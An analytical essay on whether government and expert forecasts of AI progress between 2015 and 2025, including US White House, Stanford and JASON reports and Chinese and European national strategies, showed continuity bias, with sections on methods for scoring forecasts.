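# Continuity bias in official and expert assessments of AI progress, 2015 to 2025

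## What continuity bias means and how to test for it

Continuity bias is a systematic tendency to forecast that the future will resemble the present more than it does, and so to predict too little change. Governments and researchers issued many forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) between 2015 and 2025, and several abilities in language and reasoning arrived sooner than many of those forecasters expected. Over the same period, confident predictions about self-driving cars, automated radiology and IBM's Watson system were too optimistic. It is therefore an open question whether official and expert forecasters had a continuity bias or simply made mistakes in both directions.

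### Where the idea comes from

Few writers use the phrase "continuity bias". Raskin and Swart (2020), in *Excluded futures*, apply it to international assessments of climate, energy and biodiversity, whose scenarios develop gradually from current trends and leave out both collapse and deep reorganisation. They suggest this happens because analysts face political pressure to stay within what decision-makers will accept, and because calibrating models to past trends builds continuity into the results.

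Continuity bias is familiar from the study of intelligence estimates, in which government analysts tell policymakers what they expect other countries to do. In 1983 William Casey, then head of US intelligence, formed a panel to study the estimates that had preceded large surprises. The panel traced the worst failures to analysts who forecast a single outcome from the prevailing wisdom, which led to a "prejudice toward continuity" (Bobby W., 2019, *The Limits of Prediction*).

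In an essay reprinted in Bruce (2016), *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*, Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher, partly blames continuity bias on expertise. A specialist spends years learning how a country normally works, and so has more to unlearn before taking a break with the past seriously. Betts (1983), in *Warning Dilemmas*, calls this knowledge "normal theory" and contrasts it with exceptional theory. On 9 November 1989, the day the Berlin Wall opened, CIA experts were explaining to President George H. W. Bush why it was unlikely to come down soon when a staff member came in and urged him to turn on the television. Davis also grants that the same habits of mind usually produce satisfactory judgments, because events usually go on as before.

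Intelligence analysts have also erred in both directions, sometimes predicting too much change and sometimes too little. Ford's *Estimative Intelligence* (1993) reviews the record of National Intelligence Estimates, the most authoritative analyses that US intelligence agencies produce. Their writers first overestimated how many bombers and strategic missiles the Soviet Union would build. Later, in the 1960s and early 1970s, they underestimated the goals and pace of the Soviet strategic weapons programme.

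### Three assumptions that are easy to confuse

A forecaster can assume that the future will be like the present in at least three ways. A no-change forecast assumes that a quantity will stay at its present level, and a trend extrapolation assumes that it will keep changing at its recent rate. The third assumption is about the time left to reach a goal. Under Platt's law, forecasts of human-level AI tend to stay the same number of years away, whenever people make them. In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He acknowledged Charles Platt's observation that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, and gave calendar dates to avoid the same charge. Alexander explains in *Through a Glass Darkly* that thirty years is appealing because it is far enough off that nobody asks which line of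 research will get there, but near enough to interest the audience, and the forecaster will probably have retired by then.

The three assumptions differ clearly when growth is exponential. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 in year 0 and doubles every year reaches 64 in year 6. The table shows when a forecaster working in year 3, 4 or 5 would expect it to reach 64 under each assumption. The last column adds a forecaster who extrapolates the doubling.

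| Forecast made in | Value at that time | Same level | Same yearly gain | Always five years away | Same doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 8 | never | year 17 | year 8 | year 6 |
| Year 4 | 16 | never | year 10 | year 9 | year 6 |
| Year 5 | 32 | never | year 7 | year 10 | year 6 |

In year 3, the value is 8 and the latest yearly gain was 4, so the second forecaster expects the remaining 56 to take 14 more years. That is far too long, but the yearly gains keep growing, so the forecast gets closer to the truth each year. The no-change forecaster never reaches the right answer. The forecaster who always answers "five years" is only two years late in year 3 but gets worse as the goal approaches. The same answer would have been right in year 1, so one accurate date is weak evidence of good judgment. Alexander suspects that a habit of this kind helped AI researchers look prescient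 in one survey and badly wrong in a later one. The habit can also produce dates that are too early, as it did for the enthusiasts Platt had in mind.

"Trend extrapolation" covers two different forecasts, depending on whether the forecaster carries forward the yearly amount or the yearly percentage. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's complaint that people assume the current rate of progress will continue, when technological change is exponential. In the table, this complaint applies to the forecaster who adds 4 each year but not to the one who doubles. It also assumes that growth will stay exponential. If growth had stopped in year 3, the no-change forecaster would have been right and the doubling forecaster furthest off.

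Trend extrapolation has a further problem that no choice of curve fixes. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI systems can already do at some minimal level, but that it does much worse for tasks they cannot do at all, or do only very poorly. If a score has been zero for years, there is no trend to extend, so extrapolation produces a forecast of no change, whether or not the forecaster intended one.

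### What the forecasts were about

AI forecasts also differ in the kind of AI they predict. Narrow AI is a system built for one kind of task, such as playing Go. General AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), is a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses a looser definition of AGI, a system that does most economically valuable work at human level or above. The large surveys of AI researchers use a stricter standard, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

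Language models are hard to classify in this scheme. A language model is an AI system trained on a very narrow task, predicting text, but it can then answer questions, write and program. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers.

Researchers compare such systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks suit forecasters because the result is a number. But Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score close to the maximum and the test no longer separates them. In surveys, forecasters more often predict when systems will reach milestones, which are described abilities such as writing a school essay. Somebody must then judge whether and when a system met the description.

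Anyone scoring the forecasts of 2015 to 2025 on language and reasoning needs six dates in particular:

- **June 2017.** Researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural-network design that processes the words of a passage in parallel. The leading language models of the following years all built on it.
- **February 2019.** The AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs.
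- **Mid-2020.** OpenAI followed with GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, which could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions.
- **November 2022.** OpenAI released ChatGPT, which put a language model in front of the general public as a conversation partner.
- **September 2024.** OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of the reasoning models to reach the public.
- **July 2025.** Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced gold-medal-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. Each company's system solved five of the six problems.

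These dates mostly mark when a system showed a capability under test. Deployment, its routine use in the world, follows a different schedule. A car may drive itself around a city with engineers on board years before anybody can hail one, and a forecaster may predict the first event too late and the second too early. Fair scoring has to compare each forecast with the kind of event it described.

The distinction between capability and deployment can be hard to find in the data. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers, in the survey with the most recent figures, gave median dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But according to Alexander, researchers in the first survey of the series were asked about full automation in terms of when machines "could be built"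 to do any occupation better and more cheaply, which is a question about capability. Katja Grace, who ran the survey, treated the HLMI and full automation questions as different ways of asking the same thing. Some of the 69-year gap may therefore come from wording.

### How to score a forecast

The simplest test uses median dates. A forecaster who gives 2023 as the median for some milestone thinks it equally likely to arrive before and after that year. If it arrives in 2021, the forecast was two years too late, but one such result means little. Over many milestones, about half should arrive before their median dates and half after. Continuity bias would make more than half arrive early.

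A common measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 10 percent to an event that then happened scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, while someone who gave it 90 percent scores 0.01. Answering 50 percent always scores 0.25.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10 percent chance, about one in ten of them will happen. Poor calibration is not always continuity bias. An overconfident forecaster makes the range of likely outcomes too narrow, so too many outcomes fall outside it on both sides. Under continuity bias, the surprises are concentrated on the side of greater change.

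Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making organisation, published a test of this sort. It had commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines many volunteers' predictions into a range of values with a probability attached to each. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. For each, the analyst found the percentile of the forecast at which the true value fell, reversing the scale wherever a lower number meant faster progress. These percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100 if forecasters are unbiased, and bunch towards the top if they expect too little progress.

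The questions as a whole gave no evidence of bias, but the results differed by subject. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The analyst was wary of reading much into this contrast, since one of the computing measures mostly covered supercomputers that do little AI work, and paper counts over a few months may depend on conference deadlines. Even so, the contrast is a reason not to treat "AI progress" as one quantity when assessing bias.

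The same exercise shows that forecasts can be unbiased without being very accurate. The Metaculus forecasts leaned neither way overall, but their average logarithmic score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all the site's resolved questions of this numerical type. A forecaster who treated every value in the range as equally likely would score zero.

### Surprises, shared causes and open dates

A single surprise, however large, cannot establish bias. Events with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten, and a forecaster whose 10 percent events never happened would be badly calibrated. The book *Superforecasting*, in a passage reproduced in *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch*, describes how readily people replace the hard question of whether a judgment was reasonable with the easy one of whether it was correct. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence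 Agencies*, point out that critics blame agencies for both false alarms and missed warnings, though the events may have been unpredictable. They want rival parties to agree on measures of accuracy instead of arguing about the latest failure.

Several surprises are stronger evidence of bias than one only if they are independent. Alexander reports that the judges thought ChatGPT met five survey milestones at once. If five outcomes were independent, an unbiased forecaster would see all five come early one time in 32. If a single advance in language models delivers all five together, the chance is closer to one in two. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the opposite case, in which one lucky guess looks like skill. A forecaster in 2023 who guesses the winner of the next US presidential election, and answers every question about the politics of 2025 on that assumption,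 has an even chance of an excellent record. Underrating language models was a serious mistake, but a dozen forecasts that were wrong because of it are not a dozen independent pieces of evidence of bias.

Predictions with distant deadlines are also hard to test. Suppose someone predicted in 2016 that general AI would not arrive within twenty years. Before 2036, only the arrival of such a system could prove the prediction wrong. Rapid progress in the meantime may be a good reason to doubt it, but that doubt is itself a forecast.

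Unresolved forecasts can also distort a tally. A milestone with a median forecast date of 2036 that arrived in 2025 already counts as early, while a similar milestone that will not arrive until 2045 does not yet count. A running total of hits and misses will therefore exaggerate continuity bias unless the scorer allows for this. One remedy, which works before the median dates pass, is to compare the number of milestones reached with the number experts expected by now. If experts gave each of ten milestones a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2026, they expected about two. Six arrivals would suggest that their forecasts were too slow, subject to the warning about shared causes.

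This remedy needs numbers, which official reports often lack. Bobby W. complains of analysts who fill their forecasts with "weasel words" that nobody can later check. A phrase such as "unlikely in the foreseeable future" gives no probability or date. A scorer can still check which developments a report names, what period it covers, and whether it allows for faster progress.

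## United States government assessments, 2016 to 2019

In October 2016, a White House council issued a policy report on where AI was heading. In January 2017, JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government mainly on defence, finished a study of the same subject for the Pentagon. Both used a report that a panel based at Stanford University had published in September 2016. All three date from a few months before the transformer appeared, so their forecasts are a good record of what well-informed people expected just before language models began to improve quickly.

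### The White House forecast

The main government forecast of general AI from these years is in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. To prepare for the report, White House staff held five public workshops and issued a call for comments that drew 161 responses. In the covering letter, John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the government's chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years, though they expected machines to overtake people at more and more individual tasks. In the main text, the council put general AI "at least decades" away and described this as the consensus of private-sector experts.

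The expectation about separate tasks was right. The forecasts about general AI cannot be confirmed yet, because the letter's 20 years end in October 2036 and "decades" means at least 20 years. The council's reasons for its forecasts are easier to judge now than the dates.

The council mainly argued that advances in narrow AI do not add up to general AI. It described narrow AI as a set of separate problems, which researchers approach by combining shared tools with algorithms specific to each problem. A program that plays Go cannot translate, and making it better at Go brings it no closer to translating. The council therefore saw a "broad chasm" between the two kinds of AI, and noted that decades of attempts to reach general AI by extending narrow systems had made little progress.

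This was a fair account of the systems of 2016 but a poor guide to the next ten years. The argument holds only while each new task needs its own method, and the council called this need "apparent" in a footnote. In 2020, GPT-3 removed much of the need for separate methods in written tasks, though it was trained only to predict text. The claim that nobody could feasibly generalise a narrow solution was therefore wrong as a forecast about language.

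The council also argued from history. In footnote 14, it recalled that Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. Early hopes for automatic translation were also far too high, and in the council's view the technology had become usable only in the previous several years. The council warned readers not to infer broad ability from success at one task.

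Computers eventually did what was predicted in both examples. The examples show that enthusiasts misjudged the date, by thirty years in Simon's case, but not how far the field still had to go in 2016. The council also had newer evidence that pointed the other way. In a well-known image-recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, below the human rate of 5 percent. The council acknowledged that the pace of such improvements had surprised experts, but footnote 14 mentions only the occasions when experts had expected too much.

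Elsewhere the council cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which placed general AI within the next 20 years, a pattern close to Platt's law. It also cited a finding that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. That finding applies equally to confident predictions that general AI will arrive within 20 years and that it won't. The expected arrival date had little effect on the council's advice, since it thought near-term policy should be almost the same whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified.

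### A survey with earlier dates

Sixteen pages after the "at least decades" forecast, the council described a survey of AI researchers by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Eighty percent of respondents believed that human-level general AI would eventually arrive, and half put the chance of its arriving by 2040 at 50 percent or higher. Most also expected it to surpass human intelligence later.

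These answers are hard to reconcile with the covering letter. Under the standard that US intelligence agencies adopted in 2015, "very unlikely" means a chance of 5 to 20 percent. Holdren and Smith may not have had those numbers in mind, but if they did, a respondent who gave even odds of general AI by 2040 would have to place at least 30 percentage points of probability on the four years after 2036 to agree with them. Few people who think general AI is that likely by 2040 would also think it so unlikely by 2036.

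The National Science and Technology Council did not mention two reasons for discounting the survey. First, many of the respondents had attended conferences on general AI and were probably more hopeful about it than their colleagues, and the highly cited researchers in the sample gave a median date of 2050. Second, Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, a looser standard than the council's, which covered the full range of cognitive tasks. The council called the predictions "highly uncertain" and said that such surveys would be more useful if researchers repeated them often enough to see opinions change.

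The council's own evidence contradicted its claim of a consensus that general AI was "at least decades" away. Footnote 14 gives expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries away, so some experts expected it within 14 years.

### The Stanford panel

Seventeen specialists led by Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. They considered how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030. The White House council cited their history of the field, and JASON quoted them as a consensus of prominent researchers, so the three documents agree partly because two of them repeat the specialists' opinion.

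JASON's use of the quotation is also questionable. It supported its view that general AI was not advancing with a passage in which the Stanford panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, but a technology can make rapid progress without being an imminent threat.

Like the White House council, the panel thought AI systems were specialised by nature, and that each application took years of focused research and "a careful, unique construction". It also expected AI to improve continually and incrementally, and never to deliver a life-changing product as "a bolt from the blue". ChatGPT is a clear counterexample for products, because analysts estimated that it had 100 million users two months after its release. The claim is more accurate for capability, as the models behind ChatGPT had been improving step by step since 2018.

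The panel did expect one sudden change, which was that self-driving cars might enter daily life abruptly enough to surprise the public. But they arrived slowly, unlike conversational software, which came quickly.

Several of the panel's other forecasts have dates, or at least a rough period, and can be scored:

| Forecast in 2016 | Due | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars widely adopted, a press forecast that the panel cited | 2020 | Wrong |
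| Real-time translation of conversations | "Near horizon" | Right |
| Research on robot arms useful in the home | "Perhaps around 2025" | Right, but only just: a robot vacuum cleaner that went on sale in 2025 had an arm for picking up socks |
| Flying cars and similar vehicles still uncommon | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Human teachers still needed in schools | About 2030 | Not yet due |
| Radiology not fully automated | About 2030 | Not yet due |

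In all the forecasts that are not yet due, the panel predicted that something would not happen, so a tally made today would understate how well its caution has held up in areas other than language.

### JASON's errors in both directions

The Pentagon's research office asked JASON to explain the recent advances in AI and to answer four questions about general AI. For its report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), JASON heard three days of briefings in June and July 2016. Most of the speakers came from universities, but Peter Norvig of Google also spoke.

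One of these questions was whether AI had progressed far enough to reason, plan and solve problems in large, uncertain settings. JASON replied that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, already applied to some open settings, "most notably self-driving vehicles in urban settings". It added that this progress had not come from creating elements of general intelligence. JASON's answer was too optimistic about self-driving cars and, as a guide to the next four years, too pessimistic about general abilities.

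In its summary, JASON wrote that deep learning had made self-driving vehicles practical and that they were "limited less by technology than by policy". This was wrong, since technical problems as well as regulators kept driverless cars off most roads for years afterwards. JASON was much more cautious in its chapter on military uses, but it left those reservations and forecasts out of the summary. The chapter said that self-driving cars were only just becoming acceptable in easy conditions, after millions of hours of road testing. It listed situations that still caused trouble, including snow, old lane markings left behind by roadworks, careless children and windblown garbage cans. JASON estimated that autonomous ground vehicles for combat or supply would take at least another decade of work, until January 2027 or later, and thought driver assistance more likely than full autonomy.

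JASON saw "no present signs" that the revolution in AI had a counterpart in general AI, which is defensible as a description of January 2017. But it also suggested that the technologies behind the boom might affect general AI "only modestly", and it advised the Pentagon to keep its funding for general AI modest. The suggestion about modest effects was wrong, because deep learning was the technology behind GPT-3 and its successors, the most general systems anybody has built.

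JASON recognized that the line between narrow and general ability might not be sharp. It discussed a photograph of a street accordionist and asked whether a machine could tell if a passer-by was about to put money in the musician's bag. No system could at the time, but JASON thought deep learning might make this possible, given data on a wide enough range of human activity. This proved right by 2023, when language models that also accepted images could answer questions about such a scene.

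**Hybrid systems.** JASON expected deep learning to become "an essential building block" in more complicated systems that also used other methods. It warned that the success of neural networks was overshadowing other approaches, such as probabilistic models, which had done remarkably well in question answering, machine translation and robotics. Its example for question answering was IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but later disappointed as a commercial product.

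The forecast was wrong about language. In September 2016, four months before JASON published its report, Google had announced that it was moving its translation service to neural networks. Question answering followed within a few years, and the largest gains came from making one kind of network bigger and training it on more text.

The forecast is best judged wrong for language and right for games and mathematics. JASON's leading example of a hybrid was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It searches through possible moves and uses neural networks to judge positions. Later systems for proving theorems also paired a neural network with search and a proof checker. Language models now use search engines and run programs, which makes them hybrids of a sort, but in them the network decides when to call the other software, whereas in AlphaGo the search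 calls the networks. JASON's definition of a hybrid was loose enough to include two neural networks trained against each other, and almost any modern system would meet it.

The transformer depends on a technique called attention, and section 6.4.3 of JASON's study is about "attention networks". The table of contents lists the section under "Signatures and Technological Surprise", but the chapter itself puts it under "Optimizations". The section covers only images. Much of a typical photograph is empty sky or ground, so JASON described saving computing time by using a simple network to find the regions worth examining and a more complex one to examine only those regions.

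Attention in a transformer relates the words of a passage to one another. For each word *i*, the network computes a list of numbers *q*ᵢ, called a query, and for each word *j* it computes a key *k*ⱼ and a value *v*ⱼ. The weight that word *i* gives to word *j* is

*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of the lists and the sum runs over all the words in view. The weights add up to 1, and the network forms a new representation of word *i* by averaging the values with these weights. In "the dog chased the cat because it was angry", the network can thus learn to link "it" with "dog". Researchers had used a form of attention for translation since 2014, so JASON could have covered it. The discovery it could not have known about, which Google's researchers published five months after JASON's study, was that attention could replace the older machinery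 for reading words in sequence.

JASON had described several of the other ingredients. It explained how to train a recurrent network, an older design that reads one word at a time, to predict the next word in a sentence, and noted that the network's internal state could then help to translate the sentence or answer questions about it. Yet one of JASON's findings was that neural networks depended on large sets of labelled data, with a few special exceptions. Next-word prediction needs no labels because the text already contains the right answer, which is why developers could later train on much of the internet.

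JASON also knew that bigger networks with more data gave better results, and that computing power set the limit. Networks in 2016 were sized to train in two weeks or less on 8 to 16 graphics processors, and JASON estimated that training took between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ arithmetic operations. It expected further gains to come mainly from better chip designs and more efficient networks. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, roughly 300 times the top of JASON's range. Much of that increase came from companies deciding to pay for many more processors, a decision JASON did not predict.

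JASON's judgments about the research field were often good. It was right that only large organisations with data and computing power would be able to do the most advanced work, and that neural networks would be hard to verify. It reproduced an experiment in which a network labelled a photograph as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence and then, after researchers added a pattern that people can hardly see, as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

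JASON disagreed with the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence on two questions. The study's Stanford panel expected some traditional forms of AI to return as practitioners ran into the limits of deep learning, whereas JASON doubted that rule-based systems and other older methods would advance rapidly. So far JASON has been more accurate on this question, although the panel's forecast runs to about 2030. JASON also considered large Bayesian models, which explicitly represent the probabilities of causes and effects, a fruitful rival to deep learning. The Stanford panel correctly thought that these models were falling out of favour.

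### Three warning signs

The White House council did try to plan for being wrong. At its workshops, officials asked researchers how the government could recognise that general AI might be approaching. According to the National Science and Technology Council, their answers were of three kinds:

- **Broader tasks.** A single system copes with a wider range of less structured work. The council's example was a robot that does the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person.
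- **One method replacing many.** Researchers find a method that handles applications which used to need several different ones.
- **A technical breakthrough such as transfer learning.** A system applies what it has learned on one task to others. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might then learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

Transfer learning appeared first. It was already routine in computer vision in 2016. JASON described how researchers trained a network on a large collection of photographs, kept most of it fixed and retrained the last layers on a small set of new images. An early sign for language came in November 2016, a month after the White House report. Google researchers showed that a network trained to translate between Japanese and English and between Korean and English could also translate between Japanese and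 Korean, without any training on that pair. The decisive advances came in 2018, with OpenAI's first GPT model in June and Google's BERT in October. Each learned from large amounts of ordinary text and then needed only a little further training for each new task. BERT set records on eleven language tasks.

The same models began to replace separate methods. Until then, researchers had typically designed different networks for different language tasks, such as answering questions or judging whether one sentence implied another. BERT used nearly the same network for all of them. In October 2019 Google's T5 handled every language task by turning one piece of text into another, and in October 2020 Google researchers reported that a transformer could rival the best specialised networks at classifying images. This sign was clear in language by 2019 and beyond language by the end of 2020.

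The sign about broader tasks has appeared only in part. GPT-3 met it for short written tasks in 2020, and ChatGPT made the range of those tasks obvious to the public in late 2022. The council's own example was a home robot that could do all the housework as well as a person, and no robot on sale in 2025 could do that. An official watching for such a robot would have missed AI's progress with language.

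The researchers offered these signs as rival accounts of the path to general AI, yet one technology satisfied much of all three. Those who stressed technical breakthroughs specifically doubted that broader systems or unified methods were the path. Because the signs largely shared a cause, they count as one piece of evidence rather than three. They do not establish that general AI will arrive before 2036, but by late 2020 they gave the government good reason to reconsider the phrase "very unlikely".

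### Who was watching

The National Science and Technology Council asked its subcommittee on machine learning and AI to monitor progress, keep the list of milestones up to date and report regularly to senior officials (recommendation 10). It also called on the government to follow milestones in other countries (recommendation 11) and asked companies to tell the government how their work was going and whether they were likely to reach any milestones soon (recommendation 12).

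The subcommittee's initial charter ran from 6 May 2016 to 31 July 2017, according to slides from the HPC User Forum, a group for users of high-performance computers. It was therefore due to expire seven weeks after Google's researchers published the transformer. The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI Select Committee Update Report* (2018) records that the subcommittee was still receiving assignments in autumn 2018, and that the Select Committee, a new and more senior body, had discussed how to track the federal AI research plan. NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research, documented what agencies had achieved with their own AI research in its *2016–2019 Progress Report*.

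This was mostly record-keeping on the government's own projects, while private companies were reaching the milestones in language. It is unclear whether the subcommittee ever revised its list or briefed senior officials about it, so recommendation 10 cannot count as carried out. Outside government, the Stanford study led to the AI Index, which has published measures of AI progress since 2017.

The government later followed up on parts of the other recommendations. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, whose work included comparing the United States with other countries, which partly met recommendation 11. Recommendation 12 relied on companies to volunteer information. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked the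 order in January 2025.

In 2016 commercial laboratories regularly published their findings, but the council correctly warned that competition might make them more secretive and progress harder to monitor. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and the details of its training, citing competition and safety.

The federal research plans are another way to see whether officials changed their minds. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) came out a day after the White House report and set out seven strategies, including long-term research investment, safety work and better benchmarks. President Trump launched a national AI initiative on 11 February 2019, three days before OpenAI announced GPT-2, and the council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development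 Strategic Plan* (2019) followed in June. The privacy group EPIC noted in *White House Updates National AI Research and Development Plan* (2019) that the new plan kept all seven strategies and added one, on partnerships with industry, universities and allies. According to MeriTalk (2019), a news service covering government technology, officials reviewed the original strategies in light of public comments before deciding to keep them.

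The transformer, the first GPT model, BERT and GPT-2 all appeared between the two plans. The unchanged list of strategies is only weak evidence of continuity bias, because strategies are not forecasts and neither list contains a date that could be checked against events. A government could have chosen headings as broad as safety and long-term investment whether it expected rapid progress or very little.

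## National AI strategies outside the United States, 2017 to 2019

Other governments' main AI documents came out after the transformer, unlike the American reports of 2016 and January 2017. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its development plan in July 2017, five weeks after Google researchers published the transformer design. Four European documents followed in 2018. The French and British ones came out in March and April, before OpenAI's first GPT model. The German government and the European Commission published theirs in November and December, after both GPT and BERT, so they had the least excuse for overlooking language models.

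The documents differ in purpose. The Chinese plan, translated into English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), is a set of targets and instructions for officials. Thirteen members of the House of Lords wrote *AI in the UK* (2018) as advice to ministers. *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (Villani, 2018) proposed a strategy for France and Europe. It came from a six-month mission for the French prime minister led by Cédric Villani, a mathematician who was then a member of parliament. Three federal ministries drew up the German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018). The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gave member states a common framework for their own strategies.

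These strategies are harder to score than the American reports. A target is something a government wants by a certain date, so missing it does not mean that anybody forecast badly. A decision to fund only narrow AI is not a forecast either. The table compares the five documents on four questions.

| Document | General AI | Language technology | Expected leaders and resources | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
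| China, July 2017 | A research aim in part, with no forecast | Understanding and producing text, one of eight key technologies | Chinese companies with state guidance; weak in chips and algorithms | Targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 |
| France, March 2018 | "Highly unlikely anytime soon" | Recurrent networks; translation learned from human translations | American and Chinese companies, rich in data and computing power | AI trainees to triple in three years |
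| United Kingdom, April 2018 | "Little to no progress" | Voice assistants, document summaries, telephone agents | Large technology companies, with Britain near the front | None for general AI |
| Germany, November 2018 | Outside the strategy | Part of human-machine interaction | A network of at least 12 research centres and hubs, working with industry | About €3 billion by 2025 |
| European Union, December 2018 | No forecast | Translation, spam filters, digital assistants | North America and Asia ahead in private investment | €20 billion a year over the next decade |

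### General AI and the "mundane" risks

The Lords discussed a world without work and machines far cleverer than people, but concluded that the real opportunities and risks of AI were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". They received 223 written submissions, heard 57 witnesses between October and December 2017, and visited DeepMind and Microsoft's Cambridge laboratory. But they cited only one submission, from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, for the statement that general AI had made little to no progress.

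Many witnesses with ties to AI development told the committee that Hollywood and the press had given the public too dark a view of AI. John Naughton and Toby Walsh were among those who complained that talk of superintelligence, which they considered remote, drew attention away from nearer problems. Some of these witnesses had a stake in the matter, because they feared AI would meet the same public hostility as genetically modified crops. Others blamed researchers. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič accused scientists of inflating AI's potential to win grants, and David Spiegelhalter, president of the Royal Statistical Society, complained of "utter puff" in the media but held AI researchers ultimately responsible for clarity. Both groups gave the committee reasons to discount bold claims.

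The committee recalled the "AI winters", when funding and enthusiasm fell after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised, and doubted that the excitement of 2018 could last indefinitely. Because companies were by then selling products that used AI, it still expected interest and investment to persist, and so far they have.

"Far more mundane" ranks concerns without giving a date, so events cannot strictly refute it. Many of the nearer problems that worried the committee did arrive, including convincing fake videos and personalised fraud. But the British government did not keep to the ranking. The Lords had asked it to convene a global summit on norms for AI. When ministers held one at Bletchley Park in November 2023, they devoted much of it to possible catastrophic harm from the most powerful models.

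The claim that has aged worst comes from a short French explainer, the Villani mission's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2018). It invited anyone who doubted that "strong AI", its term for general AI, was far away to have a short conversation with the most advanced chatbot. In March 2018 this would have convinced almost everyone, but less than five years later ChatGPT would have given many of the same readers the opposite impression. The forecast has no date and may still prove defensible, but the argument for it has failed. Villani had some reason to be careful, since he admits in the foreword to the main report that, like many of his peers, he "deeply underestimated" AI in the 1990s, and that the progress of the 2010s astonished him.

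The German ministries avoided the question by basing their strategy on "weak" AI, their term for narrow AI. In the best-hedged statement in the five documents, they also wrote that nobody could reliably predict how AI research would develop over the next few years, so they chose to support a broad range of approaches.

The ministries were less careful in a passage on work, where they listed empathy, creativity and solving problems in complex situations as unique to human beings. Villani similarly listed creativity, manual dexterity and problem-solving as "truly human capabilities", and wanted education to develop people's creative skills. These lists are implicit forecasts, because it makes little sense to plan schooling around an advantage that people are about to lose. The forecasts have held up best for manual dexterity and failed most clearly for problem-solving, given AI results at the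 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Creativity is more open to argument, but by late 2022 anyone could use AI to generate a passable poem or illustration.

### What they expected of language

China's State Council, which wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030, anticipated language models more clearly in one respect than its more cautious European counterparts did. It called for breakthroughs in unsupervised learning, in which a system learns without labelled examples, and for computing models with natural language understanding "at the core". It wanted machines to understand and produce text in many languages, styles and subjects, which is roughly what language models later did.

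China's State Council put natural language processing last in its list of eight key technologies, after swarm intelligence and virtual reality. It expected progress there to come from the logic of grammar, symbols for words and concepts, and deep semantic analysis, which belong largely to an older tradition of describing language explicitly. It also wanted knowledge maps with billions of entries, and it named brain-inspired and quantum computing among the fields that might transform AI. A list this long will contain something that matches almost any later breakthrough. The State Council deserves credit for naming the goal, but it did not identify the method or give language priority over its other aims. The plan also did not put Chinese companies ahead, as Baidu released its answer to ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out.

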